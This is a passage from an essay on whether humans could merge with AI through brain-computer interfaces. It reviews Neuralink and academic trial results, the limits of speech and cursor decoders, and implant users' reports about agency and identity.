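The plan might well produce a safe assistant of roughly human ability. It gives much less reason to expect a safe superintelligence, and it does nothing to restrain AI systems that are not merged with humans. When Rutt raised this, McConaghy answered that humans control the world's resources at first, which might give merged people a chance, but he called it an open question.

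### Whether the interfaces would come in time

McConaghy's plan works only if people can start while AI is still weak. In the early 2024 interview, he put superintelligence three to ten years away, between about 2027 and 2034, and admitted that BCI development was losing the race against it. He wanted at least millions of people to have BCIs, and proposed first selling devices that need no surgery, such as glasses for sending silent messages. He expected customers to then want faster connections and eventually accept implants.

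*We have to Upgrade* estimates that people are about 15 years from being able to upgrade their minds and about six from losing control of AI. Counting from 2023, when Shulman replied, the upgrade would arrive around 2038, about nine years after the loss of control. One commenter thought even 15 years was almost certainly too short, because adapting a method to humans and testing it would take about that long even if it already worked in chimpanzees. Another, who had left a doctorate in neuroscience and moved into AI safety, thought it would be easier to delay the loss of control than to speed up research on enhancement.

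Some recent papers still treat merging as an answer to AI's progress. *AI as IA* (2025) calls Musk's reasoning about obsolescence the standard argument. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) favors adding devices or lab-grown tissue to the brain over replacing parts of it, because additions can grow further as AI advances. But additions can grow this way because the brain's limits don't constrain them, so the brain may also be unable to check what they do.

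Shulman doubts that enhancement could keep people level with AI for more than a few weeks or months, because research would keep improving AI while brains stayed much the same. The benefit would have to come earlier, from better decisions about things like how to align the first AGI. *Biological superintelligence* is more hopeful, arguing that uploads, enhanced brains and brain-like software would avoid the alignment problem entirely if they came before AGI. A commenter replied that most people don't expect uploading or good brain extensions by then.

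Even if the devices arrived in time, this would mostly be an argument for self-enhancement, because the enhanced people would act before a superintelligence existed to merge with. The devices would also help researchers who make AI more powerful. The gains might cancel out, as niplav warns, unless alignment researchers got the devices first or the devices made their users wiser as well as cleverer.

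Shulman mentions one use of BCIs that requires no merger. The leaders of the United States and China might use them to show each other that they were telling the truth about a treaty on AGI. A reliable device would have to exist in time for the treaty, and each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

If people aligned an AGI first, they could wait until the danger had passed to decide whether to merge. Shulman expects that an advanced AGI could quickly develop brain emulation, which he considers more powerful than a BCI.

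### Which wishes would count

More time would not settle what an AI should learn from a brain. niplav doubts that the brain clearly separates what people ultimately value from their habits and from things they want only as a means to an end. A smoker trying to quit wants a cigarette and also wants to stop wanting one. A BCI might detect both wishes, and the craving might well produce the stronger signal. The AI would need a rule for deciding which wish to serve, such as choosing the one she would endorse after calm reflection. Recording more of her neurons would give the AI better evidence about her, but someone would still have to choose the rule.

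Another problem with Musk's phrase "collective human will" is that people want incompatible things. If each AI perfectly served its own user, a murderer's AI would help with the murder. *We have to Upgrade* warns that awful people would do awful things with far more power, so it calls for people to become wiser as well as more intelligent. It expresses hope for technology that could heal trauma and reduce fear but does not explain how that would work.

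The same worry applies to anyone who becomes superintelligent by merging. niplav suggests they might become drunk with power, or be unable to cope if a deeper understanding overturned their old picture of the world. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a 2026 post, replies that as people's thinking improves, they should understand their own motives better, which would help them keep their values stable. The post has no method yet for greatly improving thought while preserving this self-knowledge, but it proposes requiring an artificial extension to translate its work back into the brain's own activity every few layers.

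This is a sensible answer to the fear that people's values would drift by accident, but it is less reassuring about people whose values were bad to begin with. According to the post, most people's genes and culture dispose them to have less empathy for outsiders. A superintelligent nationalist might examine that disposition closely and decide to keep it. This danger would be greatest if interfaces did win the race, because the first enhanced people would have no equals to restrain them.

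### Who controls the device

Someone other than the user might also control a BCI. In *A new x-risk factor* (2020), Jack Rafferty argues that this could help a totalitarian government last indefinitely. Dictators can watch what people do, but an official who hides his doubts can still join a coup. An implant could reveal those doubts. The government could also stimulate his brain to punish every disloyal thought, or to prevent him from feeling angry at the government. Rafferty considers the risk comparable to that of nuclear war, even on conservative estimates.

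That comparison is speculative, because nuclear weapons exist, while no device today can detect political doubts reliably or create loyalty. But Rafferty's argument holds even without superhuman AI, as long as a great many people have capable implants, which is what McConaghy wants as soon as possible. Speeding up BCIs to reduce the danger from AI would therefore bring the danger Rafferty describes closer.

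Governments and companies also have other reasons to develop the technology. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that AI systems that read from and write to the brain will be among the most transformative uses of AI within a decade, including devices that continually adjust patients' brain activity. According to *AI as IA*, the American and Chinese militaries are reportedly considering BCIs that would let soldiers exchange thoughts, and soldiers usually can't refuse their equipment.

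McConaghy would give people cryptographic keys to their own thoughts, like the keys Bitcoin owners have to their coins, though he doesn't consider the problem solved. A key could keep a stranger from reading someone's brain data, but it wouldn't help if her government forced her to hand it over, or if the manufacturer could change what the implant wrote to her brain.

*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) proposes a legal safeguard, which would give AI systems that read or influence brains a fiduciary duty, like a trustee's duty to act in a client's interests. Laws and oversight bodies would support the duty. They could restrain a company in a country with independent courts, but would do little against a government that controlled the courts. The paper also proposes building the duty into the AI models themselves. An AI that reliably acted in its user's interests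 would already be aligned with her, so this safeguard depends on solving alignment, the problem Musk hopes merging will solve.

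## Trials of brain implants and what passes between brain and machine

Musk's case for merging, whether for relevance or for safety, depends on how much information a device can carry between a brain and an AI. Clinical trials now give a fair idea of what engineers can get out of a brain, but they have achieved much less in sending information to it.

### From electrodes to a moving cursor

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that helps control movement. People who receive the implant have lost most or all use of their hands because injury or disease has interrupted the path from brain to muscle. Their motor cortex still becomes active when they try to move, and the electrodes pick up the electrical pulses of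 nearby neurons.

The decoder has to be trained to interpret those pulses. During calibration, a man might see a target to the right of the cursor and try to move his hand toward it. Some of his neurons fire more than usual and others less. After many attempts in different directions, the decoder can infer his intended direction from a pattern of firing, and it moves the cursor slightly many times a second. He watches the cursor and corrects its course. Within a few minutes users stop thinking about their hand, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarizes the company's own report on its first two years of trials.

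The recording that a given intention produces changes from week to week, partly because electrodes shift, so a decoder gradually gets worse. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. Neuralink then trained new software on more than 50,000 hours of their recordings, much of it with no label for what the person was trying to do. The software learned which patterns recur, and some participants now need only about ten minutes a week. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its calibration.

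The company also moved a model from one participant to another with 99% of it unchanged, and the model still outperformed the second participant's existing decoder, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. If other laboratories can repeat this, people's motor cortices are similar enough for one person's recordings to help decode another's. Nobody has shown the same for memories or plans, and a shared thought process would require exchanging those.

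### Bits per second with a cursor

Researchers often measure cursor control with a grid of squares, on which the user selects each square as it lights up. If the grid has *N* squares and the user makes *C* correct and *E* wrong selections in *t* seconds, the usual formula gives log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *E*) / *t* bits per second. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each correct selection adds about 9.8 bits and each wrong one subtracts the same amount. Someone who makes 62 correct selections and two mistakes in a minute scores 9.8 bits per second.

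In 2017, three volunteers in a Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh reached 9.51 in 2024. In October 2026, Neuralink announced that a participant it calls P15 had set a new record of 11.32, up from the company's previous best of 10.39. Chip.pl points out that this figure comes from Neuralink's own technical post, and that laboratories' scores are hard to compare because they use different tasks.

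An able-bodied person with a mouse typically manages 8 to 10 bits per second, according to a Neuralink figure reported in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). P15's score is 13% to 42% higher, though this compares a personal best with typical mouse scores. It is a wonderful result for someone who can't move his hands, but a small gain in return for brain surgery for someone who can. The scores are close to Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second for human action in general.

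In the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery, a number of threads pulled out of his brain. Neuralink said this caused "a net decrease in the number of effective electrodes", as quoted in Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. His speed fell, but after engineers changed how the software processed the remaining signals, he set his record of 9.51 bits per second with about 15% of the electrodes active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. The second participant had about 400 working electrodes. Neuralink reports better signals in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh, and in June 2026 it began inserting threads through the dura, the membrane around the brain, without opening it.

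About 150 electrodes were enough for 9.51 bits per second, and two more years of work on the hardware and software raised the best score by less than a fifth. Extra electrodes don't seem to increase cursor speed much, though this comparison involves only two people, and people differ. Paradromics, a competitor with an interest in playing down Neuralink's results, notes that Neuralink's early scores of 4 to 10 bits per second resemble those of academic prototypes with up to 256 electrodes.

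In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its own implant, the Connexus. It got this figure by playing sequences of tones to sheep and using recordings from their auditory cortex to identify the tones. This is a reasonable test of how much an implant can record. But hearing a tone doesn't involve making a decision, so the result is little evidence of how fast a person could direct a machine.

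Neuralink has the largest of the current programs described here, though it is still small. It had implanted its device in three people by February 2025 and 21 by January 2026, according to its list of updates, and in more than 30 by November 2026, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, a statement from a London hospital's research center, independently confirms seven of them. The company says none of its first 21 participants had a serious adverse event caused by the device.

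On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, LINK. A pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence for an application to sell a device. LINK is open to adults severely paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. According to Unwire.hk (2026), participants must have little or no hand movement and should expect to take part for about 24 months. The trial will test whether they can control digital devices well enough to live more independently, and whether the implant stays safe and reliable. Neuralink hasn't said how many people it will enroll.

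### Turning attempted speech into words

The best-documented speech BCI belongs to Casey Harrell, who has ALS and can no longer speak clearly. In July 2023, surgeons placed four small arrays, with 256 electrodes in total, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to say a sentence, a decoder turns the recorded activity into words on a screen. According to ScienceAlert, he can rate or correct the words before the computer reads them aloud in a synthetic copy of his voice from before his illness. A carer helps connect the system in the morning.

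Card and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface*, report that Harrell used the interface at home without researchers present for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced about 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and the system got over 99% of words right in controlled tests, according to Particle.news' *Brain Implant Lets Man With ALS Speak and Use a Computer* (2026). Because only Harrell knew what he meant to say at home, the researchers asked him to rate the decoded sentences on a scale from completely correct to incorrect.

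Neuralink claims a higher speed. One participant in VOICE, its speech trial, reached 75 words a minute in his first week, with a 5.8% word error rate and a 125,000-word vocabulary, according to *«Телепатия»* (2026), a report by the Russian site iXBT. The company has presented early data at an ALS conference, but a week with one person is much weaker evidence than Harrell's two years. It is also unclear how accurate the decoder would be in ordinary conversation.

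Two days after that claim, Musk wrote that "output bandwidth will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" within a few years, in a post that appears in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). The current 75 words a minute is about half the pace of ordinary English conversation. Zheng and Meister calculate that a typist who copies 120 words a minute handles about 10 bits per second. At that ratio, Harrell's 56 words a minute amount to about 5 bits per second and the Neuralink participant's 75 to about 6. By that count, the best speech implants carry fewer bits per second than the best cursor implants, although talking to your family is worth far more than selecting squares.

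These systems decode attempts to speak, so the user has already chosen the words. Researchers have begun to work on decoding inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. Using inner speech would be less tiring than trying to move muscles that no longer respond. In one test described in slides by Willett (2025), the decoder got 29% of words wrong even though it only had to choose among 50. His group also tried a password that the user says silently to unlock the decoder, so that it doesn't broadcast private thoughts. But even a perfect inner-speech decoder would receive thoughts only after they had become words, and much of what happened to Ines's planning and evaluation would come before that.

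### How much of a sentence comes from the brain

Many leading speech decoders also use a language model, software that has learned which words tend to follow which. The decoder estimates how well the brain signals fit each possible word, and the language model estimates how likely that word is to come next, given the sentence so far. The system then multiplies the two estimates to rank the words.

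Suppose an implant user tries to say "bring me the bat". His brain signals fit "bat" twice as well as "bag", but the language model gives "bag" ten times the probability of "bat" after "bring me the". The system will favor "bag" by five to one. If his signals were clearer and fit "bat" fifty times as well as "bag", the system would favor "bat" by five to one. The AI therefore has less influence on the sentence as the recording improves, and the most influence when the signals are poor and the person wants to say something unusual.

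Meta has measured this effect using recordings from outside the head. Nine healthy volunteers each spent ten hours in a scanner that detects the brain's magnetic fields. They listened to a sentence, waited briefly, and typed it without seeing the text. A system called Brain2Qwerty v2 then reconstructed the sentence from the recording. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives the error rates with and without language models.

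| What produced the text | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signals alone | 55% | 28% |
| Brain signals and statistics on letter sequences | 43% | 26% |
| Brain signals and a large language model | 39% | 31% |

The system got more words right with the large language model, but it also got more letters wrong. The model produces fluent sentences even when the signals don't support them. When one volunteer's sentence began "cars are not allowed", the system returned "had she not fallen down the stairs". Without the model, the output would probably have been garbled, and anyone reading it would have known to ask again. With the fluent sentence, only the volunteer could tell that it was wrong.

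Harrell is in a much stronger position because the electrodes inside his brain give much clearer signals and he sees each sentence before anyone hears it. He can veto a sentence effectively because he knows exactly what he meant, has time to object, and can replace the wrong words. Even if the language model supplied many of the words, a sentence he has checked is still his.

The same research group also built a faster decoder that turns Harrell's attempts at speech directly into sound within 25 milliseconds, so he can stress a word, ask a question or sing a simple melody. But the software can't wait for the rest of the sentence to check a sound and correct it. Listeners understood nearly 60% of what it produced, according to Particle.news' *Brain Implant Enables Real-Time Speech for Man With ALS*. The sound follows his own signals more directly than the text does, but other people find it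 much harder to understand.

Measuring how much the AI contributes may also become harder. Roth (2026), in *Efficient end-to-end brain-to-text decoding*, replaced the separate language model with parts of Whisper, a speech-recognition system from OpenAI, and trained the whole decoder together. It got 10.33% of words wrong on a standard set of recordings, compared with 11.06% for the best earlier single system of this kind. Whisper has learned a great deal about which words go together, so a system like this still predicts language, but researchers can no longer switch the prediction off to see what the brain signals would have produced alone.

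### When AI helps with the movement

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles had AI do more of the work in "Brain-computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots" (2025). The four participants, three without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down, wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. This method is much safer than an implant but gives weaker signals. An AI copilot combined the decoded signals with its own prediction of what the user was trying to do.

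In the first task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. The paralysed man hit targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot as without it. In the second task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new positions, while the copilot located the blocks through a camera. The paralysed man finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it.

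The man chose the target and the copilot mostly contributed accurate steering, so neither could do well alone. Choosing one of eight targets takes three bits of information, which came from the man. Without his signals, the copilot could have moved the cursor smoothly to a target, but it would have picked the right one only about one time in eight. The results therefore don't show that the AI did three quarters of the work in the first task, or all of it in the second.

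This is a useful model for restoring movement, since healthy people also leave most of the steering to parts of the nervous system they aren't aware of. It is less useful for merging with a superior mind, because the researchers told participants which targets to hit, so there was a known right answer and the copilot only had to find it. Nobody changed his mind halfway to a target, wanted something that wasn't on the screen, or discovered what he wanted by moving toward it. In ordinary life, a confident prediction would do the most harm in those cases.

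Neuralink is testing a similar approach. Its decoder can predict which object on the screen the user wants and make the cursor jump to it. This saves the user some steering, but it works only for objects the software already recognizes as possible targets. Someone who wanted to draw a curve between two icons would still have to steer the cursor.

The company has also connected the implant to Grok, an AI agent from another of Musk's companies. A participant in VOICE can think "Hey Neuralink" and give Grok a task to do on his computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) says in its title that Neuralink has connected a human brain to AI, but its text describes the feature as a prototype that one person has tried, with no published accuracy figures. The participant supplies the request and Grok does everything else, as happens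 when someone speaks to a phone, so he is a user of the AI despite the implant.

### Why writing is so far behind

All of these devices read from the brain. In normal use, data flows only from the N1 to the computer, as ElonX notes. Neuralink's engineers described a chip in 2021 that could both record from 1,024 electrodes and stimulate through them, so the main obstacle to writing to the brain is knowing what signals to send, not the hardware.

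Researchers can train a decoder with examples by asking a man to try to move right and recording what his neurons do. The decoder needs only a modest sample of neurons to estimate a direction, and the man can see and correct any error. To write a thought into a brain, engineers would have to know which cells to activate, and in what order, in that particular brain. Current from an electrode also spreads to every nearby cell, including some unrelated to the message. The user might not be able to tell if the result was wrong.

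Human experiments have therefore concentrated on simple sensations, in brain areas where scientists know roughly what each spot does. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported on a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through one set of electrodes and felt its touch through another. When the arm gripped something, the system stimulated the part of his brain that represents the hand. With this feedback, his median time on standard object-handling tasks fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. The stimulation conveyed little more than where the contact was and how hard, but he no longer had to judge by sight alone whether he had hold of a cup.

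The same year, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues described a woman who had been blind for 16 years and had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. Stimulation made her see points of light, and she could identify some letters when the researchers activated several electrodes together. According to Neuralink's *Clinical Trials*, the company also plans a trial of a vision implant and has put one in a blind cat.

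Memory is closer to what a merger would need. In 2024, Brent Roeder, Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a memory prosthesis on 14 people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures and were later tested on whether they recognized them. The researchers recorded which patterns of neural firing accompanied remembering particular kinds of picture, such as animals or buildings. They then built a fixed pattern of stimulation for each kind and applied it while the patient looked at a new example.

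The stimulation changed memory noticeably in about 22% of the combinations of patient and picture type, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain did better, with changes in about 38% of combinations and more than four improvements for each decline. An earlier version of the prosthesis, which Hampson's group described in 2018, improved memory by about 35%.

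These results could matter a great deal to people with failing memories. But the patients had already seen the pictures they were asked to remember, and the stimulation strengthened, or sometimes weakened, memories their own brains were forming. Musk hopes that an implant could deliver knowledge directly. That would require putting something new into a person's memory, which this experiment didn't attempt.

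### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Merge Labs wants to avoid electrode threads and observe more of the brain than they allow. Electrodes in today's most ambitious implants reach a few millimeters into the brain and detect only nearby neurons. Norman, one of the company's founders, told Core Memory that ultrasound can travel many centimeters through tissue and still distinguish details about a tenth of a millimeter across. An ultrasound device could therefore observe areas involved in perception, memory and planning at the same time as the motor cortex.

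Ultrasound devices that monitor the brain usually measure changes in blood flow, because sound doesn't detect the electrical pulses of neurons. These changes follow the activity of neurons by a second or more. A cube of cortex a tenth of a millimeter wide also contains dozens of neurons, which may be doing different things. The images can show which small regions are active, but they miss most of the timing that a decoder would use to identify a word.

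Merge Labs hopes to solve this with proteins that Norman calls "molecular reporters". Neurons would carry or produce a protein whose response to ultrasound changed when the cell became active. The device would send ultrasound into the brain, detect the altered echo and infer what the cells were doing. Biologists already use glowing proteins to watch neurons in laboratory animals, and Shapiro's laboratory has spent years developing an equivalent for sound. Ultrasound can also influence neurons, so the company might eventually use it to send signals into the brain as well.

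Merge Labs has a plausible plan for seeing more of the brain, but it depends on a gene therapy that doesn't yet exist and an ultrasound device small and powerful enough to wear or implant. The device might sit on top of the dura at first and outside the head later. To show the exact timing of neural activity, a protein would have to respond within milliseconds. A decoder would still have to learn what the activity meant in areas where no one can simply tell a volunteer to "try to move right".

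### A thousand electrodes and 200 million fibers

Sotala and Valpola used the 200 to 250 million fibers connecting the two halves of the brain as a guide to how large a connection a shared mind would need. An N1 has one electrode for about every 200,000 of those fibers. The number of electrodes would have to double about ten times to reach a million, Sotala and Valpola's lower figure, and nearly 18 times to reach 200 million.

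An electrode isn't quite the same as a fiber, since it may pick up several neurons at once. But the fibers carry signals both ways between brain areas already adapted to each other's signals, while an N1 sends data one way, from a small patch of motor cortex to software that has to learn to decode it. So today's implants let people control a cursor very well or speak slowly. Those uses need only a few bits per second, and they provide hardly any evidence of what would happen at a million channels.

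Testing more patients won't answer the question either, because LINK will measure whether people with ALS can carry out their intentions, not whether an implant helps anyone form better ones.

To test merging, researchers would have to give healthy people and a much stronger AI a hard problem, such as designing a drug, and compare people who work with the AI through a BCI with people who use a keyboard. They would also need to run the AI alone, to find out whether the people in either group improved its work. Brain surgery on healthy volunteers would be hard to justify for this while the best implants are barely faster than a mouse. Healthy people used BCIs from outside the skull in the Meta and UCLA experiments, but Meta's volunteers were typing on a keyboard at the time, and the system still got 39% of words wrong.

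## What implant users report about control and self

Trials of brain implants measure how fast and accurately people can operate a machine, but not whether they regard the machine's actions as their own. Nobody has yet lived with an AI in their head that could out-think them, so the closest evidence comes from people whose implants move a paralysed hand, warn of a seizure or stimulate the brain to treat an illness.

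The sense of agency is the experience of being the one who causes an action. According to one influential theory, the brain predicts how a movement will look and feel, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that she caused the movement. They nearly always match in everyday life, which makes the feeling hard to study. With a BCI, software turns the intention into movement, so researchers can create a mismatch by making the software produce the wrong movement.

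### A hand that did the opposite

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) tried this with a man who had a severe neck injury and had used his implant for two years. Its 96 electrodes recorded activity in his motor cortex while he tried to open or close his right hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. A decoder identified the movement, and electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to move his own hand accordingly. A screen hid the hand and showed a virtual one in the same place.

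In half of the trials, the system carried out the movement he was attempting. In the other half, it did the opposite, such as closing the hand when he tried to open it. After each trial, he said whether he had generated the movement and how confident he was. When only the virtual hand moved, he said he had generated 94% of the correct movements and 5% of the opposite ones. When only his real hand moved, the figures were 98% and 9%.

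He could therefore usually tell when the machine had disobeyed him. In a third experiment, both hands moved, sometimes in opposite directions.

| Virtual hand | Real hand | Trials in which he said he had generated the movement |
|---|---|---|
| As he intended | As he intended | 100% |
| Opposite | As he intended | 69% |
| As he intended | Opposite | 52% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 8% |

The third row is the most surprising. The system forced his own hand to do the opposite of what he was attempting, yet in about half of these trials he still said the movement was his, apparently because the hand on the screen did what he wanted. He may have been answering about the hand he could see. His average confidence was also much lower, at 55 out of 100, compared with 84 when both hands did what he wanted. He had little feeling in his own hand, but outside the experiment he could tell without looking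 which movement the stimulation was producing, so he was not simply unable to feel the difference.

The stimulation also changed what the implant recorded. Before the hand moved, activity in his motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. Afterwards it looked more like the movement the machine had made, even if that was the opposite of what he intended. In that case, the decoder's evidence shifted away from his intended movement and toward the opposite one.

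Serino and colleagues conclude from this that giving users the right sensations should make their implants more accurate. In a merger, however, a device that acts on the brain and then reads it to determine what the person wants could wrongly register the effect of its own action as her wish.

All of these results come from one unusually experienced man, and Serino and colleagues warn that some of them may be peculiar to him.

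### Control that people only thought they had

People easily notice when a machine does the opposite of what they want. A good AI would more often do roughly what its user wanted, perhaps a little better than she could have. Several experiments have therefore varied how much a machine helps people, rather than how badly it fails.

*Mine Works Better*, a study of BCIs in virtual reality, describes an experiment in which people moved a robot by imagining movements. When the robot responded to 80% of their attempts, they rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers secretly added enough fake successes to bring this to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6, although their real control hadn't improved. In another experiment, flattering feedback helped people who had been doing badly, but those who had been doing well got worse.

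People also seem to accept a machine altering their actions if they like the result. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found that a mismatch between the decoded brain activity and what people saw generally weakened their sense of agency, except when the mismatch corrected an action they were controlling poorly.

Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration that people can feel in control without being in control, in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*. Thirty healthy volunteers wore caps that recorded their brain activity through the scalp. They trained a decoder by imagining squeezing their right hand, and practised until they could make the decoder respond. Then they put their hands under a screen that showed two virtual hands.

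In 100 trials, the volunteers began imagining the squeeze whenever they liked, and the virtual right hand closed when the decoder detected it. In another 200, a cue signaled when to begin, and the hand closed after a random delay of about four seconds, regardless of their brain activity.

After each movement, the volunteers rated how much they felt they had produced it, from 1 to 9. The average was 5.57 when they had control and 5.75 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the thirty knew they had controlled the hand only in the trials they started themselves until the researchers told them at the end.

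The similar averages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had asked the volunteers to treat 5 as the middle of the scale and to use all of it. It is more convincing that nobody noticed the fake, though that depends on the equipment. Decoders that work through the scalp are slow and unpredictable, so a random delay felt much like real control. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, point out that BCIs also give their users less bodily feedback than ordinary movement does, and tire them more. Someone with a fast implant would be harder to fool, unless the software could predict when she was about to act.

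The ratings also varied within the fake trials, where volunteers never had any control, so the variation can't have reflected differences in actual control. Volunteers tended to feel more responsible for a movement if it began at a particular point in the cycle of a brain rhythm in their motor areas, and many gave lower ratings after longer delays. Bertoni and colleagues found a similar link with the brain rhythm in Serino's participant, though they stress that it is only a correlation.

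The volunteers wanted the hand to close and it closed, which was apparently enough for them to feel that they had closed it. Suppose the AI that Ruth consults through her BCI could guess what she was about to want and do it for her. Every action would match her wishes, so it would feel like her own. As the AI got better at guessing, she would do less herself but feel more reliably that she was the one acting.

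A measure that doesn't depend on asking people about control might help. Bertoni and colleagues had Serino's participant watch a clock and report when his hand had moved. His estimates were about 0.5 seconds too early for movements he had started himself, and about 0.38 seconds too early for movements the machine had made at random. This suggests that the brain treats intended movements differently. But the machine moved his hand only while he was resting, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a machine acted just as he was about to. Bertoni and colleagues also say that the measure needs more checking.

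People also blame themselves for a machine's mistakes. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on whether BCI users can give informed consent, cites interviews that Kögel and colleagues conducted with nine users. One said "I got cross with myself" after a wrong command, assuming that a lapse in concentration had caused it. Another, Nicole, said that a robotic arm "became my arm" on about the second day of training, and she began to say that she had moved it, as she would with her own arm. This sense of ownership is a good sign in someone learning to use a prosthetic arm, but it would be less helpful to someone trying to work out whether her AI had made a bad decision.

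### Living with a warning

Users may live with an implant for years, much longer than the hours an experiment lasts. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen people who had received an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software that had learned each patient's patterns sent a warning to a handheld device. The patient could then take medication or get somewhere safe. The system only gave advice, so the arrangement was much like Ruth's, except that the advice was only about seizures.

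Four of the six patients said the technology had given them more confidence or control. One, who could now take up activities such as cricket, added, "I don't think it changed me as a person". A fifth ignored the warnings and just kept on "doing my own thing", and didn't consider the technology an integral part of themselves.

The other patient, known as Patient 3, was miserable with the device. She had dealt with her epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist, but the device was "always beeping and always red". She said it made her feel that she had no control over what she was going to do, and that she was different from everyone else all the time instead of only during a seizure. She became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

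Patient 6, one of the four who gained confidence, said the opposite. At first the device was "like an alien", but she grew used to having it with her at night and in the shower, and compared it to a teddy bear. Eventually, she said, "it was me, it became me". She slept better and could bake and take a bath safely. She also felt she could do anything and that nothing could stop her.

Gilbert and colleagues are cautious about the positive report as well as the negative one. They think someone who feels able to do anything may have a distorted view of her abilities, and they note that interviews can't establish how accurate such feelings are. Someone might also have become estranged from her former self without noticing.

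Of the people in these interviews, Patient 6 came closest to merging with a machine. Her device gave her a warning light, which would have conveyed a few bits at a time. People evidently don't need a fast connection to feel that they and a device are one, and that feeling doesn't mean the device is doing any of their thinking.

### When the device has to come out

Rita Leggett took part in the same trial. Doctors diagnosed her with severe epilepsy when she was three, and before the implant she barely left the house and couldn't go to the supermarket alone, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. With the implant, she could be at the hairdresser when a warning came and still get home to bed in time. She had never before had a self she could trust, according to the New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* She said that she and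 the device "were calibrated together" and "became one."

NeuroVista, the company that made Leggett's implant, ran out of money in 2013. She and her husband tried to buy the implant but couldn't, partly because nobody would have been left to adjust its settings or replace its batteries (Tubig and Gilbert, 2023, *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again*). She said that losing it was like losing the part of herself "that made me complete".

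Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, report on interviews with one participant in a seizure-prediction trial over six years. The patient felt more able to act and more continuous as a person with the implant, and suffered lasting trauma after it was removed. Gilbert and colleagues believe this is the first reported case of its kind, and argue that taking away abilities the device had given her may have violated her rights. The patient is evidently Leggett, and she may also be Patient 6, whose words are very similar. If so, the two papers describe the same case of fusion with a device.

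Leggett's grief is strong evidence that she depended heavily on the implant but weaker evidence that it was part of her, since a blind man might grieve as much for his guide dog. When she lost the device, she also lost the freedom to go out, and no interview could fully separate her grief over the two losses.

Her expectations may have mattered as well. Tubig and Gilbert also interviewed a man with quadriplegia whose implant sent signals from his brain to the muscles of his arm. He had known from the start that he couldn't keep it. He thought that for someone who expected to have it forever, removal would be almost as traumatic as having the spinal injury again, and would mean "losing your own identity again". He was imagining someone else's loss, but he had lived with both the injury and an implant.

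### Devices that act without asking

Leggett's implant warned her, and she decided what to do. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats conditions such as Parkinson's disease by sending an electric current into the brain, without the patient making moment-to-moment decisions. Standard devices follow settings that a doctor has chosen. Newer ones detect certain brain activity and respond to it automatically, so they more closely resemble an AI that intervenes in someone's thinking.

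Accounts of such self-adjusting devices are encouraging but brief. In Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman’s severe depression*, a woman whose implant interrupts brain activity linked to low mood says it has changed her "lens on life". Richard Pollitt, 27, has an implant that responds to signs of a seizure. Houston Methodist's *Implantable device provides new treatment option for epilepsy patients* reports that he had three seizures after his operation in January, a reduction of nearly 95%. His mother says he can't feel the device.

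That is just what a patient would want. But while Pollitt can report having fewer seizures, he can't say when the implant intervened or what his brain would have done otherwise.

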